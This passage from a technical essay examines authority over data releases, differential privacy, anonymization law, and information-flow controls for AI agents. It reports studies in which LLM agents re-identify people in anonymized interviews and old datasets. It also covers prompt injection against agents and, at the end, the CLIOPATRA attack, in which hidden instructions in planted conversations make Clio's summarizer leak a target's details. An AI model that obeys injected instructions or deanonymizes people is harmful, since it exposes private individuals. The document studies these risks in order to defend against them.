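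Under Executive Order 13526, an agency that takes over another's functions and records also takes over the authority to declassify those records. If an agency closes without a successor, each agency that holds some of its records counts as their originator and may declassify them after consulting other agencies with an interest in the subject.

Letting whoever holds a copy decide prevents permanent secrecy, but the holder may not know why the information was secret, and having a copy is a weak qualification for deciding. The rule is tolerable among agencies that all answer to one president. In the company, it would let HR publish a closed clinic's patient records because a copy happened to be on HR's server. It would be better for the clinic to name a successor with similar duties to its patients, such as another clinic, before it closes.

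### When the people in the data own nothing

The summary's label does not list the employees whose illnesses the clinic recorded. In the decentralized model, a principal who owns no policy counts as having allowed everyone to read the data. That makes sense for a stranger with no stake, but it also means that a patient with no policy counts as having agreed to publication.

In one of Myers and Liskov's examples, a medical study, the patients are the owners. Each patient's record starts with a policy that allows only the patient and the hospital to read it. A trusted program with the patients' authority removes their names and other identifying details, and replaces their policies with one owned by the researchers. The researchers analyze the data and later remove their own policy to publish the results. By then the patients no longer own a policy on the data, so they can't object. Myers and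 Liskov consider this acceptable if the study has enough patients that nobody can extract information about an individual from the results. That condition can't be checked from the labels because it depends on the numbers themselves.

Giving everyone in the data a permanent veto would also cause problems. Any one of the twelve engineers could block the salary average, and leaving out those who refuse might expose them. If colleagues already know the average for all twelve, a second average that omits one engineer would let them calculate that engineer's salary.

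A central authority avoids hundreds of separate requests for consent, but the people deciding won't suffer if they are wrong. US rules on human intelligence sources offer an alternative. The sources' identities are exempt from automatic declassification at 50 years, and agency heads can exempt them at 25. This protects sources even if they don't own the classification label, know about the release or object to it. They also have no formal say, even if they want their story told. Still, for people who can't realistically take part in the decision, a minimum level of protection that no label owner can waive seems safer than relying on the owner's goodwill. Privacy law sets a similar minimum through its tests for whether data is truly anonymous.

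### Authority does not prevent manipulation

Even if every owner agrees and every signature is genuine, an attacker may have influenced what the owners agreed to. Arden, Gollamudi and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* that a malicious user may mislead an administrator into carrying out an attack on the user's behalf. The attacker needs the administrator because the administrator's authority is real.

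Chong and Myers illustrate the problem with an auction. Alice and Bob each submit a secret bid to a program, and Alice has agreed to let it reveal both once it has received them. If Bob can change the order of the steps, however, he can see Alice's bid before making his own and win by the smallest possible margin. If he can change what the program has stored as her bid, he might get it to reveal her credit card number. Bob has no authority over Alice's data, but in both cases the program releases it using hers.

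The same thing could happen with the salary report. The head of HR approves publishing the average salary of everyone on the engineering list, and that list comes from the contractor's spreadsheet. If the contractor has deleted all but one of the names, the company will publish the remaining engineer's exact salary with the head of HR's full authorization.

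## Testing aggregates and anonymized extracts

Even if the head of HR has full authority over the salaries and nobody has tampered with the list of engineers, they still have to work out how much the published average would reveal.

### Delimited release

A policy that lets readers learn the average engineering salary, and nothing else about the salaries, is an example of delimited release. Sabelfeld and Myers define this condition in *A Model for Delimited Information Release* for programs in which the programmer marks each expression whose value may be released, such as the average of a column. They call these expressions escape hatches.

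Suppose a program *C* has escape hatches *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, all of them open to the public. Take any two starting states that have the same public data and give every escape hatch the same value. An outsider must not be able to tell the two runs apart:

if *s*₁ =ₗ *s*₂ and *e*ᵢ(*s*₁) = *e*ᵢ(*s*₂) for every *i*, then *C*(*s*₁) ≈ₗ *C*(*s*₂)

If the engineering average is the only escape hatch, this condition is the same weakened noninterference that let the salary report reveal the average and nothing more. Escape hatches are evaluated on the original data, so a program that overwrites every salary with one engineer's before averaging fails the condition. In another of Sabelfeld and Myers's examples, a shop may check whether a customer's electronic wallet holds enough to pay for an item. A program could abuse this by checking for half the maximum balance, subtracting that amount if the balance covers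 it, then checking for a quarter, and so on. Eight such checks would reveal any whole-number balance from 0 to 255. This program also fails the condition, because the policy covered only one comparison with the original balance.

Sabelfeld and Myers also provide an automatic check that rejects any program that changes a variable before an escape hatch uses it. Every program that passes satisfies delimited release, but the check rejects some harmless programs. *Decentralized Delimited Release* extends the approach to data with several owners, who can add release policies while the program runs. Its monitor likewise blocks some safe runs.

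The condition has a known gap with hashed and encrypted values. A hash function turns its input into a scrambled string that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Suppose the company allows the release of hashed employee numbers, and no two numbers have the same hash. Two files with the same hashes must then contain the same employee numbers, so the condition also allows a program to publish the numbers themselves. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a program that satisfies the condition even though it releases a password's hash and then the password. This is possible because the condition depends only on which values determine which others, not on how hard it is to work backwards.

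A proof of delimited release therefore offers little assurance about an extract that replaces names with hashes. The hashes may also be weak protection. If they are computed from four-digit employee numbers, anyone who knows the hash function can hash all 10,000 possible numbers and match the results to the extract to find each person's number.

### Two safe averages can be unsafe together

The company's design department has ten staff, who earn $52,000 on average. One of them leaves, and the remaining nine earn $50,000 on average. If the company publishes both figures and nobody else's pay has changed, a reader can calculate the leaver's salary:

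10 × $52,000 − 9 × $50,000 = $520,000 − $450,000 = $70,000

Statisticians call this differencing. Either average alone is compatible with a wide range of salaries for the leaver, but together they leave only one.

Delimited release doesn't prevent this if the head of HR has approved both averages. Any two salary files that agree on both must also agree on the leaver's salary, so a program could print "$70,000" next to the leaver's name and still meet the condition. The head of HR would probably prefer a policy that allows either average but not both. Sabelfeld and Myers acknowledge that their basic definition can't express such a policy, but they suggest an extension that could.

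Many organizations refuse to publish averages for groups below a minimum size. A minimum of five would block the average for the two-person legal department, where each employee could work out the other's salary. But the design department had ten people before one left and nine after, so both averages pass, and comparing them can reveal the salary of the person who left. Raising the minimum to 1,000 would not solve the problem, because someone can leave a group of 1,001.

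Rounding the averages helps hide the leaver's salary. If the company rounds both design averages to the nearest $1,000, the salary could be anywhere from $60,500 to $79,500. The same rounding hides more in a larger group, because the reader's calculation multiplies the rounding error by the number of people. Averages rounded to the nearest dollar would reveal the leaver's salary to within about $10 in the design department, but only to within about $1,000 in the group of 1,001.

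The company could also compare each proposed figure with everything it has already published, and refuse the second average. This works for a few figures from one file, but it becomes difficult when several departments publish figures about overlapping groups, or when a trade union has published its own survey. Every exact average is an equation with the salaries as unknowns. Ten independent equations are enough to solve for all ten designers' salaries, and two may be enough to find one person's.

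### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, deals with this problem by adding random noise to each published figure. The noise has to be large enough to hide the effect of any one person's data. Let *M* be the procedure that produces the figure, and let *D*₁ and *D*₂ be two files that differ in one person's record. For every set *S* of possible results,

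Pr[*M*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(*ε*) × Pr[*M*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*]

The number *ε* (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At *ε* = 0.1, changing one person's record can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely. The limit is about 2.7 times at *ε* = 1 and about 22,000 times at *ε* = 10.

Suppose the company counts any salary above $200,000 as $200,000. One person can then shift the average of ten people by at most $20,000 ($200,000 ÷ 10), and the average of 10,000 people by at most $20. A standard method adds noise whose average size is this maximum shift divided by *ε*.

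| People in the group | Largest shift one person can cause | Average noise at *ε* = 1 | Average noise at *ε* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| 10,000 | $20 | $20 | $200 |

With *ε* = 1, the company might publish the ten designers' $52,000 average as $35,000 or $80,000, which is too inaccurate to be much use. For 10,000 employees, the published average would usually be within a few tens of dollars of the true average.

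The noise defeats differencing in a group of any size. To find the leaver's salary, a reader has to multiply each average by the number of people it covers, which also multiplies the noise. In a group of 10,000, noise of $20 in the average becomes $200,000 in the total. Subtracting one noisy total from the other gives an estimate of the leaver's salary that is typically wrong by about $300,000, more than the cap. This holds whatever else the reader knows and whatever software they use.

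Differential privacy still lets readers learn about people in general. If a report shows that engineers typically earn about $84,000, a reader can guess the salary of an engineer whose record was never in the file. The $200,000 cap also distorts the average if many people earn more than that. The company has to choose the cap without looking up its highest salary, because a cap based on that salary would reveal something about it.

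### Setting and spending the privacy budget

Each release weakens the protection, and the values of *ε* add up. Two averages published at *ε* = 0.5 give the same overall guarantee as one published at *ε* = 1. An organization can therefore cap the total for a file, called its privacy budget, and stop publishing from the file once the total reaches the cap. With a budget of 1, the company could publish one average for its 10,000 employees with typical noise of $20, or four quarterly averages with typical noise of $80 each.

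A larger budget gives readers more accurate figures but gives the people in the file less protection, and mathematics can't determine the right balance. Setting the budget amounts to approving releases in advance, so the decision should belong to someone who could have approved them individually, which for the salary file is the head of HR.

Spending the budget can be a separate power. The head of HR might let the payroll manager use 0.25 each quarter, and the payroll manager's AI agent could calculate the average and request the noise. But an agent that could raise the total or reset the count would in effect have the power to declassify the whole file. (A similar running total could limit what an agent reveals through its messages.)

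US law forbids the Census Bureau to publish anything that would identify a person's answers, and the Bureau's Disclosure Review Board examines proposed releases. The Bureau also lets approved researchers analyze confidential records in secure research centers, but they can't take their results out until the Bureau has reviewed them. Their published papers often include the approval number.

Reviewing tables one at a time did not fully protect the 2010 census. Census Bureau staff later treated the published tables as a set of equations and reconstructed a record for each of about 309 million residents, giving their census block, age, sex, race and ethnicity. By matching these records with commercial databases, they correctly named about 52 million people, or 17% of the population. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that many of the reconstructed records could have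 been right by chance, because people of common ages and ethnic groups live on many blocks. Their objection weakens the 17% figure as a measure of harm, but reviewing each table on its own is still unsafe.

For the 2020 census, the Bureau switched to differential privacy. A committee of senior officials, the Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, set the privacy-loss budget, *ε*. Demonstration data in April 2021 used a total *ε* of 12.2. After data users asked for more accuracy, the committee chose 19.61 for the tables that states use to draw electoral districts, with 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for housing. The Bureau kept state population totals exact.

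Taken at face value, 19.61 is a very weak guarantee, since exp(19.61) is about 330 million. The 19.61 total is a worst-case limit for someone who combines every table, from the national level down to single blocks, and each table used only a small part of it. Even so, the Bureau can't claim strong protection merely because it used differential privacy. The method made the trade-off between privacy and accuracy explicit, and the committee favored accuracy.

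### Two tests for US health records

Noise is less useful when researchers need individual records, such as doctors' notes on each patient. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy rules, a hospital may treat such records as de-identified if they pass either of two tests.

To meet the Safe Harbor test, the hospital removes a fixed list of 18 categories of identifiers, including names, phone numbers, medical record numbers, dates more specific than a year and most locations smaller than a state. As *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) notes, the last of the 18 is a catch-all for any other unique number, characteristic or code. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from what remains.

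The other test, expert determination, requires someone with suitable statistical expertise to conclude that the risk of an expected recipient identifying a patient is very small, even if the recipient combines the records with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the methods and results.

The rules give advance permission to release any extract that passes either test, so neither the patients nor a regulator has to approve it. Whether a release is allowed therefore depends on a fact about the extract, and a mistake in the test leads directly to an unauthorized disclosure.

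Running a de-identification program does not guarantee that a file meets the Safe Harbor test. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a model that was trained on one collection of medical notes and found only 39% of the names in a different collection of nursing notes, while dictionary-based tools found 97%. A hospital that relied on the model's results on familiar notes and then released the nursing notes would have published most of the names in them.

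Even perfect removal of identifiers can leave enough information to identify someone. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* gives the example of a child with cancer, whom a reader might identify from a specialist clinic, a rare diagnosis and a treatment date together. IntuitionLabs, a technology company, cites a field study by Harvard researcher Latanya Sweeney that correctly named 25% of the participants in a dataset that met the Safe Harbor test. It also quotes the US health department acknowledging that both tests leave some risk.

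Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, measured how much identifying information remains in de-identified doctors' notes. They used a standard tool to remove the listed identifiers from 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of a New York hospital. They then trained a small language model to predict six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance and local income level, and the year and month of the note. An attacker could use these predictions to search a patient database and pick someone at random from the matches.

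The best version of this attack would pick the right patient 0.34% of the time, about 37 times as often as always guessing the most common answers. The model predicted sex with more than 99.7% accuracy. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, it scored 78 for borough, compared with 83 using the full notes and 59 using the diagnosis alone. Removing the listed identifiers therefore took away only a small part of the evidence about where patients lived.

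This doesn't show that outsiders can easily name the patients. Jiang and colleagues assumed that the attacker has a database of every patient, and even then the attacker would be wrong more than 99% of the time and wouldn't know which identifications were right. However, the model had only 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and used no outside information about individuals. In a file of 50,000 patients, a 0.34% risk means about 170 correct identifications. Jiang and colleagues say that statistics can't settle whether this is acceptable, because it is a policy question.

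### The European test after September 2025

EU data protection law applies to personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person, but not to anonymous information. Pseudonymized data falls between the two. An organization replaces names with codes but keeps the key that links them, so it can still identify everyone. The dispute was about whether the data remains personal for a recipient who doesn't have the key.

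The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on such a case in September 2025 (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*). The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It sent some of the comments, in pseudonymized form, to the consulting firm Deloitte. Several commenters complained that the agency hadn't told them it would share their data.

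The EU Court of Justice decided that pseudonymized data is not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it. If pseudonymization effectively prevents the recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal in the recipient's hands even though it still is in the sender's. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, calls this a relative approach.

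The Single Resolution Board still had to tell people about possible recipients of their comments. That duty arose when the Board collected the comments and could identify who wrote them, so it was irrelevant whether Deloitte could identify them too. The court overturned a lower court's judgment in the Board's favor and sent the case back.

The ruling makes the recipient part of the test. A hospital might reasonably conclude that a research institute can't identify the patients in a coded file, but that conclusion doesn't cover an insurer with its own claims records, or publication, where anyone may become a recipient. An approval that records only that the file is anonymized omits the most important check, which is whether the intended recipients could identify the patients.

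Lawmakers have since argued over whether to change the definition of personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital rules. Under the proposal, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, data would not necessarily have counted as personal even if someone could use it to identify an individual. The European Data Protection Supervisor warned that the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

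The member states rejected it in the negotiating position they agreed on October 21, 2026, which keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymization. When White reported this the next day, the European Parliament had not settled its position, so final negotiations could not begin. The existing definition and the court's interpretation of it apply until the institutions agree on something else.

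### What language models can re-identify

Both the American expert test and the European one depend on what a recipient can realistically do. Experiments in 2026 showed that AI agents with web search can do much more than the people who approved older releases probably assumed.

The first of these tests used Anthropic's interviews with 1,250 professionals about their use of AI, which were published in December 2025 with some details removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, looked at the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that discussed published work. A language model with web search matched six of the 24 to specific publications. Some of these publications were dissertations, which have a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

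Li reported the results to Anthropic a day after the release. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to publication of the raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Anthropic was relying on consent rather than anonymity for its authority to publish, so if the consent was valid, re-identification doesn't make the release unauthorized. But Li points out that the full consent process is not public, and that the interviewer assured one group of participants that their answers "won't be personally attributed to you". Participants who believed that may not have understood what they were permitting.

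*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, whose identities were known because they had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarized each user's posts and removed names, handles and other direct identifiers. An agent then searched the web for the person, costing $1–4 per profile. It correctly identified 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. It also identified 9 of 33 scientists from the Anthropic interviews, although the researchers had to judge those matches by hand.

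People who link their accounts to their real names probably don't try very hard to hide, so Lermen and colleagues warn that most pseudonymous accounts would be harder to identify. When they required 99% of answers to be correct, their more systematic attack matched 45.1% of Hacker News users to LinkedIn profiles, but only 2.8% on a difficult task linking accounts across Reddit film communities.

Old releases are vulnerable too. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) revisited two cases from 2006, when Netflix released film ratings and AOL released search histories without users' names. For Netflix, they gave an agent 1,000 anonymous rating histories and two slightly inaccurate ratings from one of them. GPT-5 found the right history 79.2% of the time, and Claude 4.5 found it 53.3% of the time. An attack that specialists had designed for this dataset succeeded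 56.0% of the time, or 60.2% with a looser setting. With eight ratings, every method succeeded at least 97% of the time.

The agents therefore did not always outperform the old attack, but they needed only plain-language instructions. The AOL test was closer to a real attack because the agent had no list of candidates. Ko and colleagues removed search histories in which users had identified themselves, then selected 40 with many clues about places, jobs or interests. An agent with web access named 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. This one-in-four rate can't be generalized to all AOL users because the researchers had picked promising cases.

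*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) reports the most detailed test of defenses. Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, so they knew whom each interview described. Volunteers could not tell these interviews from real ones better than chance. Of the 15 model configurations tested, the best five identified 47.0–48.3% of the people. Two of those five used open-weight models, which anyone can run without the developer's safeguards. Even without web search, three open-weight models identified 15–28% from what they had learned in training.

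Wen and Li then edited 143 transcripts that at least one model had already identified, and tested twelve configurations on the edited versions.

| Extra editing | Share of characters changed | Average share identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Masking names of people, places and organizations | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Masking names, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Removing passages that a trained model marks as identifying | 2.64% | 35.1% |
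| Replacing identifying details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After the names were masked, at least one configuration still identified the person in 85.3% of the transcripts. The clues were often ordinary descriptions, such as a job combined with a project and the years someone worked on it. Replacing details with false ones worked best, but it makes the data less useful for research, and some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors. Instructing the models to protect privacy cut the average identification rate to 21.6%, but this doesn't protect a published file because an attacker can omit the instruction.

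These people had already put a lot about themselves online, so the percentages don't apply to the general population. When Wen and Li tried all 1,250 real Anthropic interviews, they verified matches for 43, or 3.4%. But an average can mislead someone approving a release, because a file may be safe for most of the people in it and very unsafe for a few. An attacker can often tell who those few are, since 89–97% of the high-confidence answers from each of the six strongest models with web search were correct.

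### Approvals given before these tools existed

Government secrecy rules are generally based on the assumption that secrets become less dangerous with age, so most old US records are declassified automatically. But anonymized extracts can become more dangerous, because the public information that someone can compare them with grows and the tools improve. In one of Li's interviews, the scientist described a paper that was probably still under review. The model found closely related work by an overlapping group of authors, and Li expects identification to become easier once the paper appears.

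The tools for identifying people have improved quickly. On the 143 unedited transcripts in Wen and Li's test, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 42.0% of the people using web search. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95.1% at its highest reasoning setting. The older model's small size may explain part of the gap. But an expert who tested an extract in early 2025 with the cheap tools of the time could have badly underestimated what an attacker could do a year later.

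This doesn't make every earlier approval wrong or unlawful. HIPAA's Safe Harbor test is still a fixed list, and an extract that met it does not fail merely because language models have improved. Expert determinations are more likely to be affected, because they rest on a judgment about the recipient and the information available to them. The rules don't require an expiry date, though some experts set one. Experts should probably set one routinely, and repeat the test with current AI agents before renewing an approval. Similarly, under the European test, data that was not personal for a recipient in 2024 might become personal once the recipient can identify people cheaply.

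Renewal is useful only if the organization can still control access. A hospital that shared notes with one institute under a contract can ask for them back, or move them to a secure research center where staff check every result before it leaves. It can't recall a file it has published on the open web. AOL withdrew its search histories within days of publishing them in 2006, yet Ko and colleagues could still use them twenty years later.

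## Testing summaries and other free text

The head of HR can approve an average by approving its formula, but the one-page summary of overtime and illness has no formula. The agent might write that overtime peaked in March, that two people in the warehouse hurt their backs, or that a senior engineer took six weeks off, and each would reveal something different. Delimited release doesn't help, because nobody can specify beforehand which expression the summary will reveal. Differential privacy doesn't help directly either, because sentences have no standard method for adding noise.

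Reviewers therefore tend to look for names and sensitive words and take them out. That often leaves the secret in place.

### A calendar without the word "hospital"

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, give the example of an agent that helps schedule a meeting. It has access to the times when a user is busy and the reasons, but the coordinator, a second agent that sets the meeting time, needs only one slot that works. Suppose the user is an engineer who has chemotherapy every third Monday and rests the next day. The first agent deletes every mention of the hospital and sends the coordinator the dates when the engineer is away: June 1–2, June 22–23 and July 13–14. Anyone who has been through a three-week treatment cycle may recognize the pattern in those dates.

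No word filter can catch this, because the list contains only dates and the spacing between them gives the illness away.

Xu and colleagues measured the effect in purchasing, medical referral and staffing tasks, where facts that look harmless on their own reveal a protected fact when combined. Three small language models acted as attackers. They guessed the protected fact 33 to 67 percentage points more often when given the agents' unfiltered internal messages than when given only the public result. Redaction reduced this advantage but did not eliminate it. Access rules that blocked particular facts did not eliminate it either.

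### Limiting the answer to a fixed form

The main remedy is to replace the free text with a choice from a short list. The coordinator offers eight slots, and the engineer's agent picks one. The agent may read the whole calendar to choose, but it can't pass on a list of absences because its reply can contain only the chosen slot.

FIDES, a Microsoft system described by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, builds such limits into an agent. One of their examples is a request to read the latest three emails and create a calendar event if any of them asks for a meeting. FIDES divides the work between a planner, which chooses what the agent does, and an isolated model that has no tools:

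1. The planner has a tool fetch the emails, and FIDES stores their text in a variable that the planner can't see.
2. The planner asks the isolated model whether any email requests a meeting, and specifies a yes-or-no answer.
3. The planner reads the answer.
4. If it is yes, the isolated model extracts the date, time and participants into a second hidden variable.
5. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

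Software enforces the yes-or-no limit by blocking every token that would break the required format, a technique called constrained decoding. The isolated model therefore can't write a sentence, even if it has followed instructions in a malicious email.

FIDES then records the form of each answer in its label, next to the usual marks for confidentiality and integrity. It ranks forms by how much information they can carry:

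yes/no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text

A policy can allow a yes-or-no answer but block free text from the same source. Costa and colleagues call this an escape hatch. Sabelfeld and Myers use the same term for delimited release, but the policy here limits the answer's size rather than its meaning.

There is little evidence for constrained decoding in FIDES. With its policies switched on, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in the AgentDojo benchmark, while 152 succeeded against a basic agent without policies. But Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of that evaluation because most of the tasks didn't need it. Their security proof also covers only direct flows of data, so it doesn't rule out indirect leaks. For example, if the agent creates an event only when an email requests one, anybody who can see the calendar learns whether the email made that request without reading the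 email.

### Counting the bits

A fixed form has a finite number of possible outputs, and that number limits what it can reveal. Let *S* be the secret, *O* the output and *N* the number of possible outputs, and write *H* for uncertainty measured in bits. The information that the output gives about the secret is the drop in uncertainty about *S* once someone has seen *O*:

*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *O*) ≤ *H*(*O*) ≤ log₂ *N*

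The first step holds because an output can't remove more uncertainty than it contains. The second holds because uncertainty is greatest when all *N* outputs are equally likely. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves that a program can reach this maximum if the secret fully determines the output and all outputs are equally likely.

One choice among eight slots therefore reveals at most 3 bits (log₂ 8), regardless of what the calendar contains or how skilled the reader is. If the agent may also answer "none of these", there are nine possible outputs and the limit rises to about 3.2 bits. Free text has no useful limit. A 100-word summary drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could in principle carry about 1,300 bits. All twelve engineers' salaries, to the dollar, would fit into about 210 bits.

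The actual leak is often far below the limit. A password check can leak at most 1 bit, but *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) calculates that one guess at a random 64-bit password leaks about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average.

Even when each answer is limited, the information revealed adds up over repeated answers. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2²⁰ cases, or about a million. If the person asking can choose the questions ("Is it above $100,000?"), eighteen answers are enough to determine the exact dollar amount of any salary up to $200,000. A weekly meeting request with eight slots could reveal up to three bits each time, or 21 bits in seven weeks. The engineer's agent would have to avoid the treatment days every time, so its choices could reveal them.

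The bound also says nothing about how much a particular bit matters. "Does this employee have cancer?" has a one-bit answer.

Suppose the company replaces the overtime summary with a form with three fields: whether illness rises with overtime (yes, no or unclear), which of five departments has the worst problem, and which of four overtime caps the agent recommends. The form has 60 possible outputs (3 × 5 × 4), so it reveals less than 6 bits about hundreds of records. But if it names the two-person legal department, each employee there may learn something about the other's health, so someone still has to check what each possible answer would reveal.

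The choice of data type needs similar care. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which an isolated model can pass on only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list. The paper's shopping agent never reads product reviews and instead receives scores for each one, including a number from 0 to 10 for how strongly the review supports the product. The design also caps the length of lists, since a long enough list of numbers could spell out a message.

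These rules block an attacker's instructions, as intended, but they would not stop a secret from leaking. The number 84,000 can't carry an instruction to an agent, but it may be somebody's exact salary. For confidentiality, the form needs a limited range of values as well as a safe type. A field that allows only "under $50,000", "$50,000 to $100,000" or "over $100,000" reveals at most 1.6 bits.

### Minimum-Necessary Communication

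Even a short answer can end up in the wrong place. The coordinator might forward the chosen slot, log it or keep it in memory for months, and a collection of old slots could reveal the three-week pattern again. Minimum-Necessary Communication (MNC), which Xu and colleagues published in August 2026, limits both what an agent sends and what others may do with it.

Each message carries a contract with six parts. For the scheduling example, they are:

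| Part of the contract | Scheduling example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Scheduling this meeting |
| Recipient | The coordinator |
| Fields | Whether a slot is feasible; the selected slot |
| Lifetime | One turn of the conversation |
| Onward destinations, including logs | None |
| Memory | The recipient may not store it |

The application, or whoever sets its policy, issues the contract. The receiving agent can't write its own.

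The application also supplies a list of candidate messages. For the meeting, these might be a full explanation of the engineer's availability, a redacted version, a yes or no for a particular slot, and one selected slot. A validator discards any candidate that breaks the contract or doesn't give the coordinator enough information for its task. MNC sends the remaining candidate with the lowest estimated risk. A reference monitor, a program that checks every operation before it happens, then enforces the contract whenever an agent tries to send, forward, log, store or retrieve the message.

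Anything that another agent derives from the message inherits the contract and may tighten it but never widen it. If *F* is the set of allowed fields, *φ* the onward destinations, *ℓ* the lifetime and *μ* the permission to store (1 or 0), the derived message's contract must satisfy

*F*′ ⊆ *F*, *φ*′ ⊆ *φ*, *ℓ*′ ≤ *ℓ*, *μ*′ ≤ *μ*

The coordinator therefore can't get around the ban on forwarding by rewording the message first. This restriction extends the cautious rule for labels from who may read the data to what they may do with it, and it carries the same risk of label creep.

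A second version of the protocol keeps a running total. It estimates how well an attacker could infer the secret from everything sent so far, and charges each new message for the increase:

charge = max(0, risk after the message − risk before it)

The increase in estimated risk from each message must stay below a threshold, and the total increase must stay within a budget *B*. A message that raises the estimated risk from 0.10 to 0.16 uses 0.06 of that budget. When no candidate message meets both limits, the agent can hand the private calculation to a trusted broker, ask the user or decline to answer.

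This resembles the privacy budget in differential privacy, but it has no comparable guarantee because the amounts deducted are estimates. If the estimator doesn't detect a three-week treatment cycle, nothing is deducted for the message that completes the pattern.

### What the tests of MNC found

Xu and colleagues ran 200 scenarios from MAGPIE, a benchmark in which agents with private constraints have to coordinate, on each of three language models, for a total of 600 runs per method. Five kinds of attacker then tried to guess the protected information, first from the public result alone and then with the agents' internal messages, tool calls and memory as well. The excess accuracy in the table is the most successful attacker's improvement. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the researchers held the released text fixed and attempted forbidden operations such as forwarding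 it or retrieving it after it expired.

| Method | Attacker's excess accuracy | Task success | Forbidden reuse that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing everything | 0.326 | 0.373 | 0.976 |
| Reference monitor alone | 0.246 | 0.402 | 0.008 |
| Text-only declassifier | 0.063 | 0.325 | 0.999 |
| Short receipt alone | 0.035 | 0.528 | 0.954 |
| MNC with contracts | 0.035 | 0.567 | 0.004 |

The short receipt protected the secret as well as MNC did, so the fixed form accounts for most of the gain in privacy. The contracts controlled reuse, and a plain monitor did that nearly as well. MNC's advantage is that it both protects the secret and controls reuse. The 0.999 for the text-only declassifier was almost inevitable, since a program that only rewrites messages can't stop anyone from forwarding them.

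Sharing less also helped the agents finish their tasks. They succeeded in 56.7% of runs with MNC, compared with 37.3% when they shared everything. Small models may cope better with short messages. All three models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and two of them, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, date from well before 2026, so the improvement may not carry over to stronger agents.

Tighter budgets made the agents less useful. With *B* = 1.0, they completed 56.7% of tasks and the best attacker gained 4.8 percentage points. With *B* = 0.1, the attacker gained only 1.2 points, but task success fell to 42.1% and the agents declined to answer in about a quarter of runs.

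Some tasks have no harmless receipt, because the recipient needs part of the private evidence. In 400 cases designed to include such tasks, sharing everything succeeded 86.5% of the time but exposed forbidden information in 58.4% of cases. Basic MNC cut exposure to 4.2% but also lowered success to 68.4%. Adding the budget and the trusted broker raised success to 80.4% and lowered exposure to 1.6%, although the system had to send 41.6% of cases to the broker. The broker sees the private data, so this works only if everyone involved trusts it.

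In a test with 50 live scenarios, ordinary software produced the final message more reliably than a language model did. Formatting and copying errors cut task success to 64% when the model wrote the message, compared with 100% when software filled in the authorized fields directly. The researchers' automatic check found no leaks with either method.

The biggest limitation is that the application's developers have to write the list of candidate messages. "Minimum necessary" means the least risky message on that list that is still sufficient. If the list contains only a full explanation and a redacted one, MNC may send the dates of the engineer's absences as the minimum. Writing a good list is easy enough for scheduling but would be much harder for an agent that handles whatever its user asks.

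### Clio and summaries of many conversations

Sometimes a summary is meant to reveal what nobody thought to ask about, which a fixed form prevents. Anthropic wanted to know how people use its Claude models without having staff read their conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. The system has a model briefly describe each conversation, groups similar descriptions into clusters, and has a model write a title and short summary for each cluster. Analysts see only the clusters.

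Clio has four layers of protection:

- The model that describes a conversation has instructions to leave out private information.
- Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
- The model that summarizes a cluster also has instructions to leave out private information.
- Another model grades each summary from 1 to 5 for privacy, and Clio removes those that score 1 or 2.

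Tamkin and colleagues say that such rich descriptions make formal guarantees like differential privacy hard to apply, so they tested the layers together instead. They checked 5,000 conversations and found no private information left in the final clusters. This is good evidence about ordinary conversations, but nobody in the check was trying to defeat the system.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tests an attack on Clio. The attacker knows a few facts about a target and plants conversations that resemble the target's. If Clio puts the planted conversations in the same cluster as the target's, they make the cluster large enough to keep, and instructions hidden in them lead the summarizing model to repeat the target's details. A minimum cluster size protects people by grouping their conversations with other people's, so it can fail when the attacker supplies the other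 conversations.

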